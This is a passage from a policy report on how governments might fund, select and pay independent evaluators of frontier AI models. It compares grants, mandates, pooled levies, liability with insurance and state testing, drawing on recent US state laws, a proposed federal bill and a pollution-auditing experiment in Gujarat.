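Tools that everyone can use are better candidates for shared funding. Governments already share some of the work. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and in May 2026 AISI agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on best practice in evaluation. Neither arrangement requires a country to pay in proportion to what it gains. But a government that brings good testers and tools to a joint exercise can ask for results and expertise in return, so it has a reason to pay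 for some testers and tools before a wider agreement exists.

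## Whether mandates, levies or public testing would work better than subsidy

Trade economists generally advise governments to address a problem directly, because indirect remedies tend to create problems of their own. Panagariya applied this rule when he replied to Baldwin that a government can support knowledge directly. AI evaluation has several problems, and a general grant to evaluation firms directly addresses few of them.

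| What has gone wrong | A remedy that acts on it directly | What a general grant does |
|---|---|---|
| Firms keep useful methods to themselves | Payment for methods that others reuse | Helps only if firms must publish |
| Nobody orders a test that is worth running | A mandate, or a public order for the test | Makes the test cheaper, but developers can still decline it |
| A developer refuses access | A legal right of access | Very little |
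| Evaluators go easy on customers who pay them | Someone else chooses and pays the evaluator | Makes each fee matter less |
| A badly tested model harms outsiders | Liability for the harm, or a duty to test | Pays for tests but leaves the developer's incentives alone |

The main alternatives to grants are mandates, pooled levies, liability backed by insurance, and government testing. New York City has already tried mandating audits of software that screens job applicants.

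### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to assess candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum.

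For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool or is still looking for an auditor. The paper calls this situation "null compliance".

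For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits of hiring tools and found 116, in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many were poor evidence of fairness. Some lacked data on candidates' race or sex, and some used measures that didn't match how employers used the tools.

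The city did not enforce the law well either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review in which the state comptroller's staff examined 32 published audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The responsible city department had found one problem in the same audits. The comptroller's staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. A year of the maximum daily fine comes to $547,500, according to *Null Compliance*, whereas a discrimination case could cost an employer much more. An employer with a bad impact ratio may therefore find it cheaper not to publish.

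The mandate created only a little work for auditors, mostly the same calculation each time. An auditor who repeats it dozens of times will get faster without learning to find subtler kinds of discrimination. If a government wants auditors to learn from a mandate, it has to require demanding work and pay competent people to check it.

### Illinois will require audits from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The annual audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York State had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

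Illinois left companies less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that had revenue above $500m in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must hire a competent auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and can't make payment depend on the result. It must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

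These rules set a weaker standard than they appear to. The auditor mainly checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework, so a company that promises little could pass easily. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

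A mandate can solve the pioneer's problem without a subsidy. In the base example, customers would choose to pay only $0.7m for an evaluation that costs $1.0m in year 1. If the law requires them to buy one and no competent firm charges less than $1.0m, they have to pay $1.0m. The pioneer then has no early losses to recover, so copying does it much less harm. As costs fall, competition lowers the price. But this works only if the law excludes incompetent firms, because otherwise a developer could hire one that charges $0.3m for a cursory evaluation.

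The small number of customers is a harder problem. If the law covered eight companies, it would create eight audits a year for all audit firms combined, while the invented firm alone does 20 evaluations. The comparison is rough, because auditing a company is probably a bigger job than testing one model. Still, a duty on so few companies won't produce an industry like financial auditing, which has thousands of clients.

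### A federal licence for evaluators

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would set two levels of duty for AI developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer counts as large if, over three years, it has revenue above $50m and spends at least $1bn on AI development. Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5bn and spending above $10bn would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department.

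The IVO's job would be more demanding than the auditor's. It would judge whether the developer's protections against catastrophic risk are adequate, whatever the developer has promised. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The government could order extra assessments, for example after a serious incident.

This second duty would begin up to a year after the government first licenses an IVO with the capacity to do the work. If no firm qualified, the largest developers would never have to hire one. A fairly small grant that helped the first firms qualify could therefore bring the requirement into force. Helping more than one would be sensible, since a single licensed firm could charge what it liked.

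The bill resembles a proposal that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in 2023 under the name "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete and invent their own methods, while the government checked whether they achieved the outcomes. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can.

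Competition would give firms a reason to improve, which grants often don't. But if developers choose their own regulator, firms may compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw licences from bad regulators, and the bill would require this if models an IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. Since catastrophes are rare, a careless IVO might go undetected and keep its licence for years.

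The bill may not pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before a House committee. A LessWrong commentary, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the bill's provision for the staff who would run the scheme. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of this kind. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one target, so Congress might end the Illinois audits before they begin.

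The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. Kalkar and colleagues report that it and the leading developers have endorsed a "voluntary accord", under which developers continue to choose and pay their evaluators. This approach has some merit for now, because if Cotra is right that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger of losing control of AI, a law might lock in a bad test. But a firm that hires and trains staff under a voluntary accord relies on customers who can leave at any time.

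### When the developer pays

Before 2008, banks that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank that failed to get AAA, the top rating, from one agency could go to another, so a strict agency lost the fee without protecting investors. According to Kalkar and colleagues, banks got top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages by shopping around like this, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

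Frontier developers are in much the same position as those banks. Defenders of the arrangement reply that an evaluator caught being lenient would lose its reputation and might be sued. They add that the law can require developers to change evaluators every few years, so that no evaluator depends on one customer for long.

The invented firm illustrates how far reputation helps keep an evaluator honest. Once mature, it has five customers and makes a profit of $4m a year. If it loses a customer, its profit falls by $2.8m a year until it finds a replacement. The example assumes that an honest, unfavourable report would certainly drive the customer away, and that public exposure as a lenient evaluator would close the firm at once. With ten years of profit at stake and an interest rate of 5%, leniency is more profitable if the chance of exposure is below the figure in the table.

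| The firm's situation | Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|
| Five customers, and it can replace the lost one after a year | about 9% |
| Five customers, and it can never replace the lost one | 70% |
| Fifty equal customers, and it can never replace the lost one | 7% |
| Five customers, with two years left before a compulsory change | about 17% |

Reputation is a good safeguard in a large market, but evaluators of frontier models have only about five customers, which makes it a weak one. Compulsory rotation helps a lot in this example. It would help less in practice, because the evaluator's next customer will be another of the same few developers and will have noticed how strict the evaluator was. Rotation also wastes knowledge, because each new evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems work just as the old one had become good at it.

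Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO would be liable for a catastrophe only in cases of death or serious injury, and only if the claimant proved wilful misconduct. This protection may be necessary, since few firms would take on the work if missing one danger could bankrupt them. But the bill would also let developers choose their evaluators, which would give evaluators a reason to be lenient, and the threat of lawsuits would do little to deter them.

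Evaluators sometimes speak out even when it might displease a customer. Apollo Research generally charges for its work, yet it complained publicly about OpenAI's restrictions. But in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a scheme in which factories no longer chose or paid them.

### Pooled levies

With a pooled levy, developers fund audits without choosing their auditors. In a version published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and then assign one to each audit. Developers who joined would pay fees into the clearinghouse, and the money would also help new firms enter the market.

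The clearinghouse's main weakness is that joining would be optional. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, and if two or three of the largest did, the clearinghouse would have little money and little to audit. The government would have to make membership worth having, perhaps by requiring it for public contracts.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their fund would work as follows:

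1. A law obliges companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on the size of the company and on how much work its models are likely to need.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. Neither developers nor evaluators govern it, and a public body approves its budget and fees.
3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts.
4. Qualified IVOs bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. An independent committee oversees the choice, which considers expertise and security before price. Where several firms qualify, they may take turns.
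5. The developer can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
6. The fund pays the evaluator as it completes each stage, whatever it finds.

The amounts in this example are invented, because the proposal doesn't set any. Suppose the fund buys 20 evaluations a year at $1m each, and five developers share the cost.

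| Account | What it pays for | Example ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | The evaluations themselves | 20 |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, retests after a fix, and responses to incidents | 2 |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Temporary grants for reusable methods, training and tests of evaluators' skill | 1.5 |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across many evaluations | 0.5 |
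| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals and financial audits | 1 |

Each developer would pay $5m a year. For the smallest company that the FRONTIER Act counts as very large, that is about 0.3% of average yearly revenue. As practice brought the cost of an evaluation down to $0.5m, the core account would shrink from $20m to $10m, and the fees could fall too. The savings would then go to the developers who paid for the learning, which answers the complaint that taxpayers would be buying cheaper evaluations for AI companies.

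The account for shared methods and new entrants is an infant-industry subsidy, although developers pay for it. It would cost $1.5m a year in this example and could close once new entrants no longer needed it, while the rest of the fund continued.

If a developer refused an evaluator access, the scheme's arbitration authority would make a binding decision about what the developer must hand over. The evaluator could also formally report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't get a clean report by withholding documents.

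No model on Kalkar and colleagues' list routinely assigns private evaluators to a whole industry. Compulsory fees from companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors, but those companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies' fees pay for reviews by a government agency rather than private evaluators. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closest, because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay, but it does this only when it sees a need.

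A single fund's mistakes could also harm the whole field. If the administrator favoured one method, every evaluator would have to learn it to get work, and the field would lose the variety that helps it find mistakes. Some of the people who wrote the proposal also work for evaluation organisations that could win contracts from the fund, which gives them an interest in it.

### Liability and insurance

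A government could leave testing to the market and make developers pay for the harm their models cause. Developers would then want insurance, and insurers would want to know how dangerous each model was before setting a price. An insurer loses money if an evaluator is too lenient, so it has more reason than the developer to choose a strict one.

Liability works when a developer can afford the losses it might cause. Suppose an evaluation costs $1m and lowers the chance of a $1bn accident by 0.2 percentage points. It prevents $2m of expected harm, so it is worth buying. A developer that would have to pay the whole $1bn would buy it. A developer with only $300m of assets and no insurance can't lose more than that. The evaluation would save it only $0.6m in expected losses, so the developer would not buy it. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would restore the incentive, if an insurer would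 offer it.

Insurers may well refuse to cover catastrophic AI risks, because they have no record of past losses to calculate from. They also have little reason to share what they learn, since knowing the risks better than their rivals lets them set better prices. Liability is therefore more promising for everyday harms, such as a customer-service system that leaks data, than for the dangers that METR studies.

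### Testing by the state

The state could also do the testing itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined when it should. They studied nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the computer security of nuclear plants. They divided an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, because a different body can do each part. They proposed making the decision in three steps.

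The choice depends first on how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the risks are severe for outsiders or poorly understood, if the information is sensitive, or if checking the company's claims is expensive. Public bodies are heavily involved in every part of auditing an aircraft. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence on the security of radio devices, and the state only checks the auditors.

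The second step is to ask who has, or could build up, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. This question matters most when the audit is less critical. The third step is to match auditors to each part of the work. For AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially tests of the model's internals. Private firms, under public supervision, could handle audits of a company's management and security, and tests based only on a model's answers.

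The study found that public bodies do more where audits are critical and a few companies dominate the industry, but it did not measure whether those regimes work better. It is useful evidence of what American governments have tended to do, but it doesn't prove that they were right.

If governments follow the advice, the infant-industry argument applies less widely than its supporters might hope. The most dangerous models come from a few companies, and testing them involves secret information, so the state would be closely involved in the work that teaches evaluators the most. Private firms would still have plenty of work if the number of audits grew. The state could also share its tools, as the UK institute did with Inspect.

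State testing may need hundreds of staff in the United States or the European Union, and governments often cap salaries well below what developers pay. Political control is another concern. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and partly for that reason it prefers private auditors under government oversight. By contrast, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

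### The five instruments compared

| Instrument | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What others can learn | If the support ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to firms | Taxpayers | Usually the developer, which controls access | Whatever the grant requires firms to publish | Firms need fees or donors |
| Mandate | Developers | Usually the developer | Redacted reports | Customers may stop buying |
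| Pooled levy | Developers, through the fund | The fund | Shared methods and combined findings | Developers choose again, or stop buying |
| Liability with insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer or the developer | Little, since insurers compete on what they know | Insurers have less reason to ask for tests |
| State testing | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The state | Tools and results that the state releases | Trained staff leave, perhaps for private firms |

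Of the five arrangements, only the grant is meant to be temporary. A firm that relies on the other four is self-supporting only in the sense that a financial auditor is. It earns its fees, but many of its customers would not hire it unless the law required them to. That seems a reasonable definition of maturity for an industry whose work mainly protects people other than its customers. A government should adopt this definition openly at the start, so that if it later repeals a mandate and firms lose business, nobody concludes that the firms failed.

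A government can combine these instruments, and some depend on others. Under a mandate without a levy, the developer still chooses its evaluator, and few developers may pay a levy if it is optional. For frontier models, a compulsory levy with a right of access, alongside state testing of the most sensitive risks, would address more of the failures than a grant can, but this combination would require a law that Congress has shown little sign of passing.

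### What a subsidy could still do

Illinois has just over a year left before its first audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* presents the delay as time to build expertise, but the law gives developers no reason to pay for an audit before 2028. The state could pay for eight trial audits in 2027 at $1.0m each, or $8m in total, on condition that the auditors publish their methods and that developers grant the access the law will soon require. The subsidy would stop on the day developers had to start paying, and because that date is already in the statute, it would be harder to postpone than one in a ministry's plan.

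Some firms will prepare without help, because they expect the mandate to bring them customers. Accenture, for example, is already building its evaluation business with Anthropic. Public money would do more for smaller firms, whose newly trained staff might leave for a richer employer before the first paid audit. The risk that Congress will cancel the mandate does not in itself justify a subsidy, because it makes the new capacity less valuable to the public as well as to investors.

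A mandate doesn't pay for open methods either. A grant for shared tools and published methods would pay for them directly, and would be useful under any of the other four instruments. Grants for tests that no law requires and no customer wants, such as work on dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, would also be useful under any of them, although those grants may have to be permanent.

If no mandate or levy passes, grants may be the only instrument available, and what they paid for will matter a great deal. A firm that used its grant to hire staff for audits that never came would have to lay them off, but METR, the state institutes and developers' own testers could keep using any methods and tools it had published with the money.

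## How governments choose which firms to support or approve

A grant for trial audits or shared tools does little good if it goes to a firm that can't do the work, and officials may find it hard to tell which firms can. Suppose a fifth of AI models have a serious flaw, which a careful evaluation firm finds 60% of the time and a careless one never finds. The careful firm then gives 88% of models a clean report, and the careless firm gives all of them a clean report. If an official thinks a firm is equally likely to be either kind and then reads one clean report from it, the chance that the firm is careful falls only from 50% to 47%.

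A longer record helps governments tell careful firms from careless ones, because a careful firm would produce 20 clean reports in a row only about 8% of the time. But developers may work harder on safety when they know a careful firm will evaluate them. The careful firm then has few flaws to find, and its reports look much like a careless firm's. Developers who buy evaluations also have difficulty telling the firms apart, and some may prefer the careless one.

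### Grants, purchases, designations and assignments

A government can give a firm money, buy a test from it, designate it as qualified or assign it to a job, and each requires a different judgement.

| What the government does | What officials have to judge | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a grant | Whether a project is worth trying and would not happen anyway | The money, though others may still use whatever the firm published |
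| Buys a test | Whether the firm can answer one particular question | A wrong answer about one system |
| Designates a firm as qualified | Whether it will do good work on jobs that nobody has described yet | Many buyers trust a poor firm |
| Assigns a firm to a job | Which qualified firm has the skills, time and independence for it | A poor report that carries official authority |

Firms have an interest in blurring the difference between government support and government approval. A firm that wins a grant for an unusual prototype may advertise the grant as approval, even though officials funded an idea that might not work and never checked whether the firm's ordinary work was reliable.

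### Britain's grants

Britain's £11m AI Assurance Innovation Fund is for new testing methods, not routine audits. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), it will pay for research, pilot projects and prototypes in the eight sectors of the country's industrial strategy. The OECD entry, last updated in late July, lists the fund as active but names no recipients.

The UK government ran an earlier and much smaller scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which awarded just over £500,000 to four teams to develop better ways to audit AI systems for bias. Their projects covered health care, recruitment, finance and higher education. The challenge encouraged the teams to work with regulators and to treat fairness as a social question as well as a statistical one. It ended in March 2025, and the teams' tools are now public. That is a reasonable return on a small sum, but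 the government has given no figures on how many auditors use the tools.

Another British scheme used a selection rule close to the infant-industry argument. When the science and technology ministry announced AI Security Institute grants for researchers and non-profits, it gave priority to work that would not happen without the money (DSIT, 2025). This is the right criterion, but it is hard to verify, because every applicant has a reason to claim they meet it and officials never see what they would have done without the grant. Officials could at least ask for evidence, such as a rejected funding bid for the same project.

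### Contracts in Brussels and pairings in Singapore

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, buys technical assistance from firms instead of subsidising them. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9m of work, divided into six lots. Five covered types of risk, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. METR is one of its contractors. Separate lots suit a young industry because a small firm that knows only biology can win the biology lot. The office also gets work it can use even if the firm later closes.

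The AI Verify Foundation, which the Singapore government set up, found customers for AI testing firms through its Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot launched in February 2025 and paired the firms with organisations that were already using generative AI. By May it included 17 of these organisations and 16 testers. The participants found that ready-made test data rarely suited a particular application, and that testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers.

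The pilot gave testers practice on real systems, which a grant for a prototype may not do. But it aimed to work out common practices, not to rank the 16 testers, so a government would have learned little from it about which ones to hire again.

### California and Connecticut

No organisation can yet be an IVO in California. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and sets no date for the first designation. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses.

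An independent verification organisation (IVO) may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. However, an IVO that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons that include misleading reports, poor records and security lapses.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the June version of the bill, under which a seven-member commission would have published a minimum standard for AI systems and a more demanding one. IVOs would have been the auditors capable of judging systems against the higher standard. Fathom sponsored the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it. The signed law has neither the commission nor the two standards, so the agency must decide which organisations are good at assessing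 AI without first deciding what standards AI systems should meet.

A companion law covers ordinary AI auditors. California must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell the kinds of audit the law covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They must pay a fee, supply information about themselves and sign a statement with each audit that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct. The registry will make bad auditors easier to trace, but registration will be weak evidence that an auditor is good.

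Connecticut has designed a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check AI products against safety standards set by the state. The pilot will last four years, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. It is in section 47 of House Bill 5222, which UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists as Public Act 26-100. That bill replaced a similar provision that lawmakers had already passed in Senate Bill 5 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

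AI companies don't have to take part. One that passes gets a seal of approval, and Fathom says it can also use the result as evidence in its favour if someone sues it. These benefits give companies a reason to pay for verification, but also to look for the most lenient of the five IVOs, since a pass from any of them seems to bring the same legal benefit.

A research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. If the institute counts how many companies earned the seal, a lenient IVO will look the most successful. It would learn more by having a sample of the approved products retested.

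### How selection rules can favour the wrong firms

Officials who can't judge quality directly tend to ask for things they can count, such as years in business or previous clients, and established firms have more of both. Connecticut's limit of five firms makes the pilot easier to supervise, but those five will gain up to four years of practice and a state approval that a sixth can't get. California's registry law exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. This avoids duplicating their profession's own regulation, but it also makes entry a little cheaper for accounting firms than for a new specialist.

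Rules can also preserve old methods. California's agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the systems well, but their employers will be subject to the tests the groups recommend. A criterion based on today's benchmarks would also become outdated quickly, as METR's software tasks did.

The UK government delayed certifying firms and their methods partly because it feared that a certificate would suggest agreement on good practice where none exists, and that firms would then be slow to change a certified method. Cost was also a problem. Under an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because it was expensive.

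Britain therefore plans to start by setting standards for individual practitioners. A consortium will draw up a code of ethics and a list of the skills that assurance work requires, and later perhaps a professional qualification, with auditing as a possible first specialism. Staff keep their qualifications when they change employers, so qualifications help new firms as much as old ones. But a qualification shows only that an auditor is competent, and a competent auditor may still have reasons to do the work badly.

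Kalkar and colleagues suggest approving each firm only for a defined kind of work. A firm approved to assess AI tutors in schools, for example, would not automatically be approved to assess the cyber capabilities of business systems. They would also let small firms use written procedures and declarations of interest instead of a compliance department. A bill in Ohio would go further and let the state withdraw an IVO's licence once its methods become obsolete. That rule is sensible for this field if state officials can recognise obsolete methods.

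### The dispute over effective altruism

In September 2026, Curi reported that critics had singled out some outside evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would oversee. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and its donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Examples of these ties included the investigator's marriage to Paul Christiano and an Anthropic employee's recent move to METR.

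METR defended itself by citing its refusal to take developers' money and the timing of Christiano's appointment. AI companies and safety officials argued more generally that AI research has always been a small community, and that people who have worked for developers are well placed to judge what models can do.

The two complaints allege opposite biases. Someone with friends at Anthropic might go easy on the company, while someone who believes AI could destroy humanity might exaggerate the danger. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic's risk reports are decent evidence against the first bias. They don't settle whether the second exists, and METR's funding policy has little bearing on that either.

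A less personal version of the criticism seems stronger. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that a badly designed system could miss the harms that affect people most. According to Kalkar and colleagues, who quote the article, it found that many evaluators share social circles and "similar schools of thought" with developers' staff, which could produce a "monoculture". This concern is close to Bak-Coleman's about the Forum's members, and it applies even if every evaluator is honest.

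Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few people who understand frontier models. An early draft of California's registry law would have barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of an audit, or from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only during the audit, and adds a general ban on relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. The draft was clearer and easier to enforce, but it could have kept a researcher who had just left Anthropic from auditing the company during the year when their knowledge was most current.

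The suggested replacements have interests of their own. The head of AI at Booz Allen, which sells evaluations, told Curi, perhaps rightly, that many evaluations look only at performance and neglect, for example, how often a model writes insecure code. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They have the expertise, but they would also have a motive to find fault with a rival.

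### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to get honest work from auditors comes from audits of air and water pollution in India. In Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor from those the state regulator had certified. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

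The experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory had no say over the money.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and took the same measurements again. These visits are called back-checks.
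- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

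The factories' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary between factories). That average drop is modest, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which presumably had the most to fear from an honest report.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully for the factories that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This matters for AI because governments are putting much of their effort into deciding which firms to license. Gujarat had already certified its auditors, but that did not stop them from inventing results when a factory was paying.

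The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show which had the most effect. A government that copied only the cheapest of them might get much less benefit. California's law, which lets companies choose and pay their IVOs, includes none of the three.

AI evaluation also differs from pollution auditing in ways that make the scheme harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and a good supply of auditors, so an auditor who upset one factory could find plenty of other work. A second engineer could also check a reading fairly accurately by putting a probe in the same chimney. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model would deceive its users.

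### Payment rules that reward vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay AI auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor chooses to be careful or careless. A careful auditor detects an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of money, because good tools and staff are expensive. A careless auditor detects nothing and breaks even.

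The companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how to behave. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and the adaptable ones, which cause the trouble, are safe only when their auditor is careful. Over time, auditors and companies copy their most successful peers.

The government has 1.2 units to offer. It could pay every auditor a flat amount, or pay a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. It could also pay all auditors but take the money back from any who miss an unsafe company, which Bova calls a vigilant incentive. The table gives the average result for a careful auditor, then for a careless one.

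| Payment rule | Companies adapt to the auditor | Companies are always unsafe | Companies are always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 0.2 or 1.2 | 0.2 or 1.2 | 0.2 or 1.2 |
| Bounty | −1 or 0 | −0.28 or 0 | −1 or 0 |
| Vigilant payment | 0.2 or 0 | −0.57 or 0 | 0.2 or 1.2 |

Being careful pays better for an auditor than being careless only under the vigilant payment, and only when companies adapt. The flat payment never makes care worthwhile, because careless auditors receive it too.

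A bounty discourages careful auditing when companies adapt to their auditors, even though it seems to pay only for results. These companies behave well when the auditor is careful, so the auditor catches nobody and earns nothing. Auditors learn to stop investing in better tools, and the companies go back to taking risks. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a careful auditor of these companies still collects none of it. Bounties could also tempt auditors to exaggerate what they find.

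A vigilant payment rewards the auditor for keeping companies safe, even if it never catches an unsafe one. The payment must exceed the extra cost of being careful, which is 1 unit here. In the model, each auditor oversees two competing companies. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, even a careful auditor usually loses the payment, because it keeps the money only if it catches both, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If companies are always safe, auditors can become careless without losing the payment, and some companies will eventually take advantage by becoming unsafe. As a result, not every auditor in the model ends up careful.

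Like a bounty, a public rating based on how many serious problems each firm finds would penalise a firm whose clients had become safer because they expected a thorough test. Rating firms on how many deliberately planted flaws they find avoids this, because a careful firm always has something to find.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to frontier AI. The benefits weakened when Bova reduced the number of AI companies from 50 to 10, and frontier evaluators have about five customers. The model also assumes that the government finds out when an auditor has missed an unsafe company. A real government would need its own staff to watch for incidents, and many failures might never come to light.

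Suppose the hypothetical firm from the earlier sections can save $0.2m by doing a $1.0m evaluation carelessly. The government pays it $0.3m for each evaluation and takes the money back if it finds the work was careless. Losing the payment deters carelessness only if the firm has more than a 67% chance of being caught. If officials repeat one evaluation in five, and the repeat exposes careless work half the time, the chance is 10%. To deter careless work, they would then have to fine the firm $2m each time they catch it, which is twice the cost of the evaluation.

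Few new firms would enter an industry with fines like that. Excluding firms from future work is more practical, since the mature firm in the example would lose $4m a year in profit. A consistently careless firm that does 20 evaluations a year has a 12% chance of going undetected for a year. An equally careless firm that does two large studies a year has an 81% chance, and could continue for about five years on average before being caught. Back-checks are therefore better suited to routine audits than to long investigations like METR's at Anthropic.

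### A selection procedure that could start now

A government doesn't need a new law or a developer's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or AI systems its own departments use. It could start with those and apply what it has learned from Gujarat and Bova.

1. Officials choose one narrow kind of work, such as checking whether an office assistant can be tricked into leaking confidential files, and invite any firm to apply, however new it is.
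2. Applicants declare their owners, funders, recent employers and close family ties to developers. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess, or whose immediate family do.
3. Every applicant tests the same system, in which a state institute has planted flaws. The judges read the reports without knowing who wrote them.
4. The government admits every firm that reaches a published pass mark, and each must requalify after a year.
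5. For each job, officials draw a firm at random from those with no conflict of interest.
6. The government pays a fixed fee and holds part of it back for some months in case a serious failure comes to light.
7. A second firm repeats one job in five. The first firm doesn't know in advance which jobs these will be.
8. A firm that did poor work corrects it at its own expense, and one that does so repeatedly leaves the pool.

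Ten jobs and two repeats at $1.0m each would cost $12m, roughly the size of Britain's fund, plus the cost of running the entry test. A narrow test of an office assistant should cost much less than $1.0m, so the same money would probably pay for more than ten jobs.

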